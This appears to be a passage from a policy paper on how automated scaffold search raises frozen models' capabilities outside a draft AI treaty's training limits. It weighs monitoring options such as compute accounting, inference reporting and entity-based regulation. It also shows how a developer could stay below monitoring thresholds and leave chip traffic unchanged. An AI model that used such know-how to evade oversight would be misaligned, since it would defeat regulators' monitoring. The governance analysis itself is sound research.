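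Gains that grow with capability would be a problem for the draft agreement, because the models that benefit most already exist and would stay in use. New models trained under the limit would be smaller and gain less, but a company with a 2026 frontier model could keep improving that model's scaffold.

Gains that shrink for strong models are only mildly reassuring, since the benchmark may have become too easy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from OpenCode on software repair but 7.3 points on ProgramBench. Research towards superintelligence has no maximum score and is more like ProgramBench than software repair. Frontier models would probably keep gaining from better scaffolds on such research, though none of these studies measures how much.

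If small models gain a lot, enforcement becomes harder. The four small models that Wang and Huang tested each fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, far below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Better scaffolds could spread abilities that now require a data centre to computers too small to be monitored.

But the evidence doesn't suggest that small models would catch up with frontier models. Lin and colleagues compared three agents. Even when the weakest used the updates that helped it most and the strongest used those that helped it least, the strongest led by 18.6 to 35.2 points on every benchmark. Kim and colleagues also found that a small model with an optimised scaffold could not match a larger one on hard questions. So a freeze would still deny developers a stronger model to build on, even if it left them considerable room to improve the models they have.

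### Separating size from training

An experiment would have to vary size and training compute independently. A model with 4 billion weights trained on 42 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and so does one with 40 billion weights trained on 4.2 trillion tokens. Training each size again on a tenth as much text would add two models at about 10²³ FLOP. Researchers could then fine-tune a copy of each model on the same reasoning traces to see how much this kind of training changes the result.

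Each of the eight models would run in three scaffolds (a minimal one, one designed for small models and one designed for strong models) with the same number of tokens. The tasks should range from simple repairs to research projects that take a person weeks, so that every model can partly do some tasks and none gets close to a perfect score. Researchers should publish the raw scores, because readers can calculate points, ratios and CEGs from them but can't recover the scores from a single summary figure.

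If the two models at 10²⁴ FLOP reached similar scores with the best scaffold, and both did clearly better than the models at 10²³, training compute would be a sound basis for a limit. If the fine-tuned models at 10²³ matched those at 10²⁴, a limit would also need to account for the larger model that generated the traces. To find out whether the pattern holds at the frontier, AI companies would have to run the same tests on their largest models and disclose their training compute.

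## Automated search over prompts, code and agent designs

A developer who isn't allowed to train a stronger model can still use scaffold search, in which software proposes changes to the prompts, code or agent design around a frozen model, tests them and keeps the ones that raise the score. This is similar enough to training that a law regulating training needs to state whether it covers scaffold search.

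### The formal problem

Let M be a model with fixed weights, H a scaffold and x a task. Running M inside H on x produces a result, and a scoring rule r turns the result into a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lee and colleagues, who built the Meta-Harness system, define the goal as finding the scaffold with the highest average score over tasks of the relevant kind:

H* = arg max over H of E[r(M, H, x)]

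Here E means the average. Weight training solves the matching problem, holding H fixed and looking for the best weights θ:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[r(θ, H, x)]

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which a system's prompts and weights together make up its "learnable parameters". The program it describes, also called GEPA, changes only the prompts.

Search and training both need example tasks and a score, and both improve a system through repeated updates. Both can also overfit, meaning the system improves on the example tasks in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

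Training and search differ in how they produce the next version. Training usually follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would improve the score. Ordinary text has no such gradient because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Search therefore uses a proposer, usually a language model, to write a whole new version, which must then be tested to see whether it is better. The proposer can use more feedback than a score. When a program fails to compile, reinforcement learning may use only a score of 0, while a proposer can use the error message to find the faulty line. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this richer feedback lets search learn from far fewer attempts.

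### One run of Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues published Meta-Harness in March 2026. One of their searches looked for a scaffold to help gpt-oss-120b, with its weights frozen, sort texts into categories. The texts came from the same three tests that Kim and colleagues later used, covering criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions. The model receives labelled examples one at a time, and the scaffold decides which to store and show. The search worked as follows:

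1. The researchers supplied several existing scaffolds, including the note-keeping system ACE. Software ran each one on practice tasks and saved its code, scores and full logs in a folder.
2. The proposer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, looked through the folders and worked out why earlier versions had failed.
3. It wrote two new scaffolds, each a single Python program.
4. Software checked that the new programs ran, tested them on the practice tasks and saved the results in new folders.
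5. After 20 rounds and 40 new scaffolds, the researchers tested the best ones on tasks that the proposer had never seen.

The winning scaffold builds a prompt that lists every possible category, adds the most relevant stored example of each, and then shows pairs of similar examples from different categories. It averaged 48.6% on the test tasks, 7.7 points above ACE, and added 11,400 tokens to the model's input, compared with 50,800 for ACE. The score rose by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases, but fell by 2 on chemical reactions.

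Access to the full logs improved the search most. When the proposer saw only code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3% on the practice tasks. Adding summaries of the logs gave 38.7%, while adding the full logs gave 56.7%. In a search on harder programming tasks, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, and reading at this scale takes a capable agent. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved. The gains a frozen model can get from search therefore depend partly on the proposer's training.

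A second search looked for a way to use a store of more than 500,000 solved maths problems. After 40 rounds and 109 candidates, it produced a program that uses keywords to assign each question to one of four subject groups and selects solved examples differently for each group. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, the program raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%.

Lee and colleagues call all five models "held-out", although they had used one of them, gpt-oss-20b, to choose the scaffold. This didn't inflate the result, since the other four gained about 5.1 points on average. The more serious problem is that ordinary retrieval did nearly as well, with standard keyword search adding 3.4 points and embedding search adding 4.0. The automated scaffold search therefore added only about 1 point more than existing retrieval software.

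### A model that revises its own scaffold

Meta-Harness can use a strong model to propose changes that help a weaker one. In *Self-Harness* (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues had the same frozen model do the tasks and propose changes to its own harness. Software runs the model on a set of tasks and groups the failures by cause. The model then suggests several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The software tests each edit on the original tasks and on a second set whose logs the model never sees. It keeps an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It then merges the edits it kept and starts the next round.

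Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine combinations. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. The smallest was on SWE-bench Verified, where the same model's score rose from 52.0% to 55.5%.

Many of the surviving edits were simple. The scaffold for MiniMax M2.5 gained an instruction to create a first version of the required file early, and a warning against repeating a failed approach after 50 tool calls. The scaffold for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained a rule against rerunning a failed command unchanged. In one earlier run, the Qwen model had struggled to edit a script that the task required, then deleted it and stopped. With the revised scaffold, it rebuilt the script and checked the output.

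The second set of tasks isn't an independent test, because it helps decide which edits are kept. If a useless edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score on each set, a quarter of them would pass by luck. On the second set of SWE-bench tasks, GLM-5 rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. Luck can't explain the gain on AppWorld, but Zhang and colleagues started from a deliberately minimal scaffold, so some of that gain may come from improvements a competent engineer would have made by hand.

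### From better wording to new algorithms

Earlier systems searched over smaller pieces of text. OPRO, from 2023, gives a model a list of past attempts with their scores and has it write a better one. DSPy, also from 2023, is a framework for building systems from several model calls and tuning their prompts. Lee and colleagues estimate that OPRO uses about 2,000 tokens of information per round and GEPA about 8,000, while Meta-Harness can generate up to 10 million.

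GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, has a model read the logs and rewrite one prompt, and keeps the new prompt if it does better on those tasks. It chooses which version to build on from those that did best on at least one task, rather than always using the one with the best average, so that later versions can draw on a prompt that solves an unusual problem. For HotpotQA, GEPA began with a one-line instruction to write a second search query. The prompt it produced includes guidance to search for a linked subject missing from the first result. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The optimised scaffold in Kim and colleagues' tests fixed its search in much the same way when it found the article on George Litto.

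Other systems redesign the whole agent. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a model programs new agents, building on its earlier discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and creates new ones by modifying agents selected from it. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan et al., 2026) points out that this approach suits coding agents, because coding is both the skill being improved and the skill needed to make the improvements.

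Planning a trip doesn't have that advantage. Paul and colleagues ran a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine on travel and shopping tasks, with a budget of 4,000 trial plans per search. The share of fully correct travel plans rose only from 25.0% to 30.4%, and the share of correct shopping baskets stayed at 50.8%. In the shopping search, 41.8% of the edits repeated a pattern already tried. They then gave the proposer a record of earlier edits and their effects, and aimed some proposals at the most common errors. With the same budget, the scores reached 64.4% for travel and 66.7% for shopping. The first search had stalled well short of what the frozen model could do, so a plateau in one search is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

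In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a model also proposes code and the system keeps what scores well, but they look for new algorithms instead of better agents. AlphaEvolve's targets include mathematical conjectures, scheduling rules and low-level code for chips. The resulting algorithms can run without the model that wrote them. If someone used such a search to look for new training methods, Article VIII would restrict the research even if the search itself didn't count as training.

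### Search compared with weight updates

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and changes the weights to make the better ones more likely. On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA did better by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used as few as about 700, up to 35 times fewer. But they note that recent reinforcement learning projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. Their result shows that search can learn faster from a small number of attempts, but not that it would still be ahead after a long training run.

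Lee and colleagues also compared Meta-Harness with TTT-Discover, and Meta-Harness scored 11 points higher on the text-classification practice tasks. They ran only the text-search part of TTT-Discover, so they were comparing two kinds of search.

In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with reinforcement learning. The Engineer writes a scaffold, and the Solver uses it to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment.

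| What Wu and colleagues trained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The Engineer only ("harness-only") | 80.5% |
| The Solver only, with no written scaffold ("weight-only") | 89.5% |
| The Solver only, with scaffolds from an untrained Engineer | 90.5% |
| Both models | 97.0% |

The label "harness-only" is misleading, because this version changes the Engineer's weights. Both models also started out fine-tuned for agent tasks. A separate run in the same paper began at 83.0%, so the score of 80.5% is weak evidence that training the Engineer alone helped.

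Wu and colleagues also ran tests with the Solver's weights fixed, which give a better measure of the scaffold's contribution. The fully trained Solver completed 91.5% of tasks without a written scaffold and 96.5% with the best one, a gain of 5 percentage points.

Comparing training with a search that involves no training requires combining results from two papers. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta-Harness around an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B and raised its ALFWorld score from 40.7% to 60.7%. Wu and colleagues report almost the same starting score for that model, 40.6%, and 89.5% for a model of that size after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The papers may have used different test tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. For a small model on this kind of task, changing the weights raised the score much more than searching for a scaffold did.

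Changing both can also hurt performance. When Wu and colleagues trained the two models in long alternating phases, success rose to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. In one test, a later Solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without a scaffold. With a scaffold saved from an earlier phase, it ran out of time after 50 turns. Because of a bug, the scaffold didn't record that the sponge was clean and kept sending the Solver back to clean it. An earlier Solver had succeeded with the same scaffold. Search around a frozen model avoids this kind of mismatch between model and scaffold.

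### Frozen models with trained helpers

Some systems described as improving a frozen model also train a second model, which makes the improvements. The next table includes Harness-R1 and WHALE, which Wu and colleagues describe.

| System | Model that does the task | Model that revises the prompts or scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Meta-Harness | Frozen | An existing model with no further training |
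| Self-Harness | Frozen | The same frozen model |
| Harness-R1, Turbo Harness | Frozen | Trained by reinforcement learning |
| WHALE | Fine-tuned | An existing model with no further training |
| JoMoHa | Trained by reinforcement learning | Trained by reinforcement learning |

Under a weight-based definition, training the helper is a training run. The draft agreement begins to require approval at 10²² FLOP. A model with 9 billion weights would have to train on more than 180 billion tokens to reach that threshold, and few helpers would need close to that many.

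A developer may not need to train a helper model to adapt a scaffold to each task. Turbo Harness starts with a scaffold from Meta-Harness and a written record of what worked during the search. A trained helper with 9 billion weights then adapts the scaffold to each task. On a set of software repairs, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.7% to 64.0%. With the untrained helper, the rate was 50.0%. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Opus 4.6 as the helper, with no extra training, the rate was 61.3%. A strong existing model could therefore provide about four-fifths of the gain without any change to weights.

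### Cost, transfer and overfitting

Lee and colleagues report that a search takes a few hours and typically tests about 60 scaffolds. Most of the work is running the tests. In the *Turbo Harness* experiments, Zhang and colleagues paid $1.56 per task to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a Meta-Harness scaffold on a newer version of TerminalBench. At that price, testing 60 scaffolds on 89 tasks would cost about $8,300, not including the proposer. A company could easily afford this, and so could many individuals.

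Once found, the scaffold may save money in use. On the software repairs, Meta-Harness cut the cost of each attempt with Haiku 4.5 from $0.33 to $0.15, not counting the cost of the search. The researchers stopped every attempt after 40 steps, so part of the higher success rate may come from finishing within that limit.

The results often carry over to related tasks and other models. Lee and colleagues' classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the model with no examples. It did worse than ACE on three of the nine, including the bank customer queries, where Kim and colleagues also found a problem. The maths scaffold improved the results of four models that were not used in the search.

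Some of the improvement usually disappears on new tasks. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for scaffolds for simulated robots controlled by two frozen Qwen models. Success rose by about 14 points on the tasks used in the search and 10 points on separate ones, averaged over both models and two kinds of task. The true loss is probably larger, because they report the best score that any version achieved on the separate tasks.

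The programming results are less convincing. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness narrowly beat the hand-built Terminus-KIRA, but on the same tasks that had guided the search. *Turbo Harness* tested both with Sonnet 4.5 on 44 held-out tasks, where Meta-Harness scored 50.5% and Terminus-KIRA scored 52.3%. The gap is small and the models differ, but the result does not support the idea that automated search already beats good engineers at this work.

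Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in weights, because a reader can see a list of memorised answers. This helps with crude cases, but not when a sensible-looking rule happens to work only on the practice tasks.

### Does scaffold search count as training?

The draft agreement's phrase "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" covers trial and error on a model's weights but not the same procedure applied to prompts or a scaffold's code, even when the tasks, scores and chips are the same.

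Article II ties parameters to the neural network itself and separately excludes prompting. That should defeat the argument that prompts count as parameters because researchers such as Agrawal and colleagues call them "learnable parameters".

Whether the law should treat changing text and changing weights alike is a harder question. The best reason to do so is that search can sometimes replace fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues offer GEPA to developers who can't fine-tune the best models, and a treaty would put many more developers in that position. If search gives them a similar gain on the task they care about, the legal distinction may seem arbitrary.

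Automated search is also easier to define and document than ordinary prompting. It has an operator, a set of test tasks and a record of every version tried. A regulator could ask for that record without intrusively monitoring users, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

One argument for treating scaffold search differently from training is that the search produces readable code. Scher and colleagues worry about training partly because it sets billions of weights that nobody can interpret, rather than producing lines of code that people can debug. Lee and colleagues' scaffolds are about 100 to 1,000 lines long, and deleting one restores the earlier system. However, reading code isn't always enough to predict its effects, as Opus 4.6's six failed rewrites on TerminalBench-2 showed.

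A stronger argument against counting search as training is that inspectors could no longer rely on traffic between chips and fingerprints of the weights to show that a data centre was complying. A search runs existing models, so the traffic looks like ordinary use and the fingerprints stay the same.

Compute limits would also miss most searches. Suppose a company tests 60 scaffolds on 89 tasks with a model of 100 billion weights, and each task takes 3.15 million tokens of input, the average for Meta-Harness in the *Turbo Harness* experiments. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, the search takes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less if the software caches repeated text. That is a third of the amount at which the draft agreement requires approval. Some searches succeed much sooner, as when Meta-Harness matched the final results of the next-best methods on text classification after only four evaluations.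 A limit low enough to cover that search would also cover a company that compares a few prompts before releasing a product.

These practical objections seem decisive for a rule based on counting operations and inspecting chips. Search could still be harmful, though, and it is unclear whether the draft agreement's research restrictions would cover it.

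## Proposals for covering frozen-weight gains, and their costs

Under the draft agreement, a company can improve a model by scaffold search without reporting a training run. Proposals for closing this gap range from lowering the limits on training to regulating everything a large developer does. They differ most in how closely someone would have to watch people's use of AI.

A hypothetical case makes these proposals easier to compare. A company gets approval to train a model of 100 billion weights and uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit. A year later, it rents 16 H100s, few enough to operate outside a monitored facility, and tests 60 scaffolds on 89 tasks. The search takes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a few days on those chips. It raises the model's score on a set of research tasks from 30% to 60% without changing the weights.

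### Lower limits and safety margins

A government could keep the weight-based definition and lower the limit, so that models stay below the dangerous level even after later improvements. Inspectors would check the same things as before, but the lower limit would ban some training that would otherwise be legal. To offset a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 9, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might have to fall to between 1.1 × 10²³ and 2.3 × 10²³, depending on how much less smaller models gain from these improvements. Either limit would ban a training run as large as GPT-3's in 2020.

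The margin also has to last until the next review. If new methods multiply an old model's gain by g each year and reviews happen every T years, the margin must be at least g^T. With a review every two years, that is 9 if gains grow by a factor of 3 a year, and 100 if they grow by a factor of 10. Davidson and colleagues note that policymakers could plan better if researchers established how fast these gains accumulate and whether they have a limit.

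Ord describes a more targeted version, with one threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to use heavy inference. He warns that a second threshold would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful. The model in the invented case would fall just below even the lower threshold. A stricter limit would have prevented the company from training it, but limits on new training don't affect the larger models that already exist.

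Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to capabilities with a "safety buffer", in which protective measures such as restricted deployment begin at a lower capability level than the one considered dangerous. They cite a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

Suppose a model solves each of six dangerous tasks in 20% of its attempts and never solves four others. Its average score is 12%, but the safeguards begin because it counts as passing six of the ten tasks. If a later scaffold raises its success on those six to 80%, the safeguards are already in place. The buffer gives no warning about the other four, which a new tool might make solvable. In the invented case, a model that scores 30% by sometimes solving most of the tasks would trigger the rule before the search, but one that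 always solves the same 30% of tasks would not.

A buffer restricts some models that would never have become dangerous, and it depends on honest testing. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller buffer would be enough if developers also analysed their customers' inputs and outputs and cut off risky enhancements. That replaces part of the buffer with surveillance of users, and it doesn't help when a model's owner runs it privately.

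### Anthropic's schedule for new tests

A developer also has to decide when an old test result is no longer valid. Anthropic's voluntary policy once tied new tests partly to "effective compute", which combines training compute with gains in efficiency, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the original rule and the 2024 change. The current wording is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

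| Policy | Trigger based on the model | Trigger based on time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training | Every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools |
| October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, not counting post-training | Six months of accumulated post-training enhancements |
| July 2026 | A newly deployed model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable | A Risk Report every three to six months |

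Scaffold search doesn't raise effective compute, so under the first two versions only the time limit would have caught the hypothetical case. Under the 2026 version, a new scaffold might not appear in a published report for about seven months, because a report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The policy requires an earlier analysis when Anthropic deploys a much more capable model, but it is unclear whether an old model in a new scaffold counts as one.

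The quality of the tests matters as much as their timing. In a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had not shown everything the models could do. The commenter considered the risk low because the models were still far from the thresholds, but this reason becomes weaker as models get closer to them.

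The 2026 policy also gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't calculate the size of its buffer. The company commits to external review when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can also request a review, but that review may stay private. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the public reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

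### Testing at several inference budgets

Davidson and colleagues want evaluators to test models with the best enhancements available at the time. Ord adds that testing a model without reasoning tokens is not enough if people could run it with a lot of inference. He says the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

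Caparelli Piochi proposes three technical annexes to the Code that would make this more specific. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities with that budget. For high-risk uses, providers would keep full reasoning traces and show them to auditors on request.

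The declared budget would be more informative for agents if it limited tokens per task rather than per call. An agent limited to 100,000 tokens per call can use 50 million on one task by making 500 calls. Results at several budgets would also show whether the score was still rising at the highest one.

Developers have enough compute to run such tests, but the tests use a lot of it compared with developing the improvements they are meant to catch. For the invented model, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt would take about 10²² FLOP, which is 1% of the training compute but three times the compute of the scaffold search. If a rule required a full test after every new scaffold, testing would account for most of the compute used to develop one.

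In the invented case, the company might not need a new test. If the new scaffold stays within the declared budget, the declaration is still accurate even though the score has doubled. Regulators would need another trigger for retesting, such as a large gain on the developer's own benchmarks, and would have to rely on the developer to report it.

Keeping the traces would intrude on users' privacy. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers choose no retention. A logging rule would have to override that choice for high-risk uses, and the written reasoning it preserved could still be misleading. Caparelli Piochi accepts that his declaration works only where a provider controls the infrastructure. For models with public weights, he proposes disclosure in the model's documentation, which doesn't stop a user from exceeding the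 stated budget.

### Counting more of the compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, not only the final training run. It defines development to include curating data, "creating scaffolding" and testing. The company in the invented case would therefore have to count its search, including the scaffolds it rejected.

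Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned about creative accounting. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but they object that this figure excludes the reasoning model whose outputs helped train it. They would let developers estimate figures they can't measure and exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. In return, developers would file an itemised report that an auditor could check. They also propose separate thresholds for money and compute, since data written by people is expensive but uses no computation, while the reverse is true of data written by a model.

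Adding the search raises the company's total only from 9 × 10²³ to about 9.03 × 10²³ FLOP, and the company could run nearly 30 such searches before reaching 10²⁴. A threshold in dollars would work no better, because a search like this costs thousands of dollars rather than millions. The itemised report would be more useful than the total, because a regulator who read that the company had tested 60 scaffolds could ask what they achieved.

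A different company might download the model and run the same search. Casper and colleagues exempt the compute behind open resources that a developer obtains from others, so this company's compute count would start at zero. They suggest removing the exemption when the developer itself released the resource within the previous six months. They note that regulators may want a special rule for work on open models that are already above a threshold, but do not specify what it should be.

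Counting all inference after release would make the compute total much larger without making it a better measure of capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, and cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training. At that ratio, a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would use another 8 × 10²³ for inference and reach 10²⁴ through heavy use alone. Compute per task is a better guide to what a model can do, but only someone who can see the tasks can measure it.

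### Reporting and capping inference

Caputo suggests that cloud companies report unusually heavy inference, which would put the duty on a few firms that already keep records of their customers. The reporting threshold would be hard to set. The scaffold search used as much computation as 17 million answers of 1,000 tokens from the same model, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a chatbot whose million users each asked 17 questions.

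Companies that sell models as an online service already have most of the necessary records. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already run commercial technology for fifteen. Providers count the tokens in each request for billing, and most can limit how fast a customer uses them. The ratings don't assess whether the technology would withstand an adversary. They are also largely one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

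Rate limits would slow a search without preventing it. The hypothetical search processes about 17 billion tokens, so a limit of a million tokens a minute would stretch it to 12 days, or less if the company spread the work over several accounts. But the company runs its own model on rented chips, so no outside provider counts its tokens. The cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but not what they computed.

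Finding out would require access to the text or new technology in the chips. Ansari expects that secure hardware could prove within two or three years which model produced an answer. In the invented case, that proof would only show that the company was running its approved model, which nobody disputes. Ansari adds that monitoring each query affects users' privacy, while monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

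He finds that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. This is his least encouraging result for a treaty, because the government suspected of cheating may control the cloud company whose cooperation a domestic regulator can often assume.

### Restricting research on scaffolds

A government could also restrict research into improving a model's capabilities without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing this when they write that research controls would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. An explicit proposal would extend the controls to research on general methods for building or searching over scaffolds, and keep an exemption for specific applications.

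This would cover the invented company, because it was trying to improve the model's performance on research. It would not cover a search aimed at accounting software, even though a scaffold found for one kind of task sometimes helps with others. To tell the two searches apart, an official would have to read the code, the test tasks and perhaps the developers' notes. Caputo argues that restricting algorithmic ideas would be costly and that the ideas would leak anyway. Scaffolds could leak easily because they are short and simple to copy.

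Controls would affect publication more than private work. If researchers could no longer publish general scaffolds, an improvement found in one company would take longer to reach thousands of others. But the largest companies, which have the strongest models, would keep finding improvements internally.

Such a ban would also make safety testing worse. Evaluators need the best scaffolds to find out what a model can do, and many of those come from open research. An exemption for evaluators would help, but it would give a licensed group the methods the ban is meant to keep people from developing.

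### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. Such a law can apply whether or not scaffold search counts as training. Once a company qualifies, its duties can extend to everything it does that creates serious risk, including work on models it has never released.

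Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Ord thinks the risk that companies improve their best models in secret strengthens the case for regulating the companies directly. He also sees great value in requiring them to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. Casper and colleagues suggest regulating developers or families of models because two versions may differ by only a little fine-tuning, and testing each one separately would be wasteful.

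Entity-based regulation would intrude deeply on a few companies and hardly at all on everyone else. Inspectors could read internal test results, interview staff and ask which scaffolds the company uses for its own research. They would learn about a doubled score from the company's records instead of trying to infer it from traffic between chips. Companies could still conceal results, but they would have to keep many employees quiet.

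The weakness of this proposal is that it covers only "large" companies. At the cost per operation implied by DeepSeek's figure for V3, a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would cost less than $2 million. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the hypothetical company could be too small to count as large. A law that covered it anyway would also have to cover many start-ups and university laboratories. A large company could also try to move its scaffold work to a small partner. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer would help with this, because it treats separate legal entities in a formal partnership as one.

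In a treaty, entity-based rules could supplement a limit on training but not replace it. They give inspectors access to a company but don't limit how capable its models may become, and a government that wanted to cheat could set up an undeclared laboratory.

### The objection about ordinary software

A definition of training broad enough to cover the invented search would also cover a lot of ordinary work. A bank that automatically compares 60 prompts for its customer-service assistant is doing the same thing as the company, on different tasks. So is a hospital that tests several ways of searching its guidelines. If every such project needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors, the treaty would regulate much of the software industry, and most of the reviews would find nothing dangerous.

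One reply is to define the regulated activity broadly but exempt small projects, as compute thresholds do for training. That works poorly here because dangerous searches may be no larger than harmless ones.

Another proposal is to regulate the result. Developers could search freely, but they would have to report any system that scored above a set level on tests for dangerous capabilities. The bank and the hospital would have little to do if they didn't have to run the tests themselves. A regulator could require testing only for scaffolds that target sensitive work, such as cybersecurity or AI research, and only when they are built around models above a certain level. The invented company would then have to test its system and report the outcome. A general scaffold built for some other purpose could still escape notice.

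A government could also put the duty on the model's supplier instead of on scaffold builders. *Beyond Training* describes Williams and colleagues' argument that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer should come before direct regulation of those who build on its models. A supplier can watch for dangerous improvements and withdraw access only if it runs the model for its customers.

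Ansari also discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier to delay some rules until AI can automate enough compliance work to bring its cost below an acceptable level. For scaffolds, software could run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests each time a developer saved a major new version. That would address much of the complaint about paperwork, but thorough tests would still require expensive computation, and the rules would be delayed while models kept improving.

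These replies work better for some duties than for others. A requirement to test and report could apply to a limited group of developers without disrupting much ordinary work. A ban or prior-approval rule would have to clearly distinguish dangerous searches from routine ones before a search began, when even the developer doesn't know what it will find.
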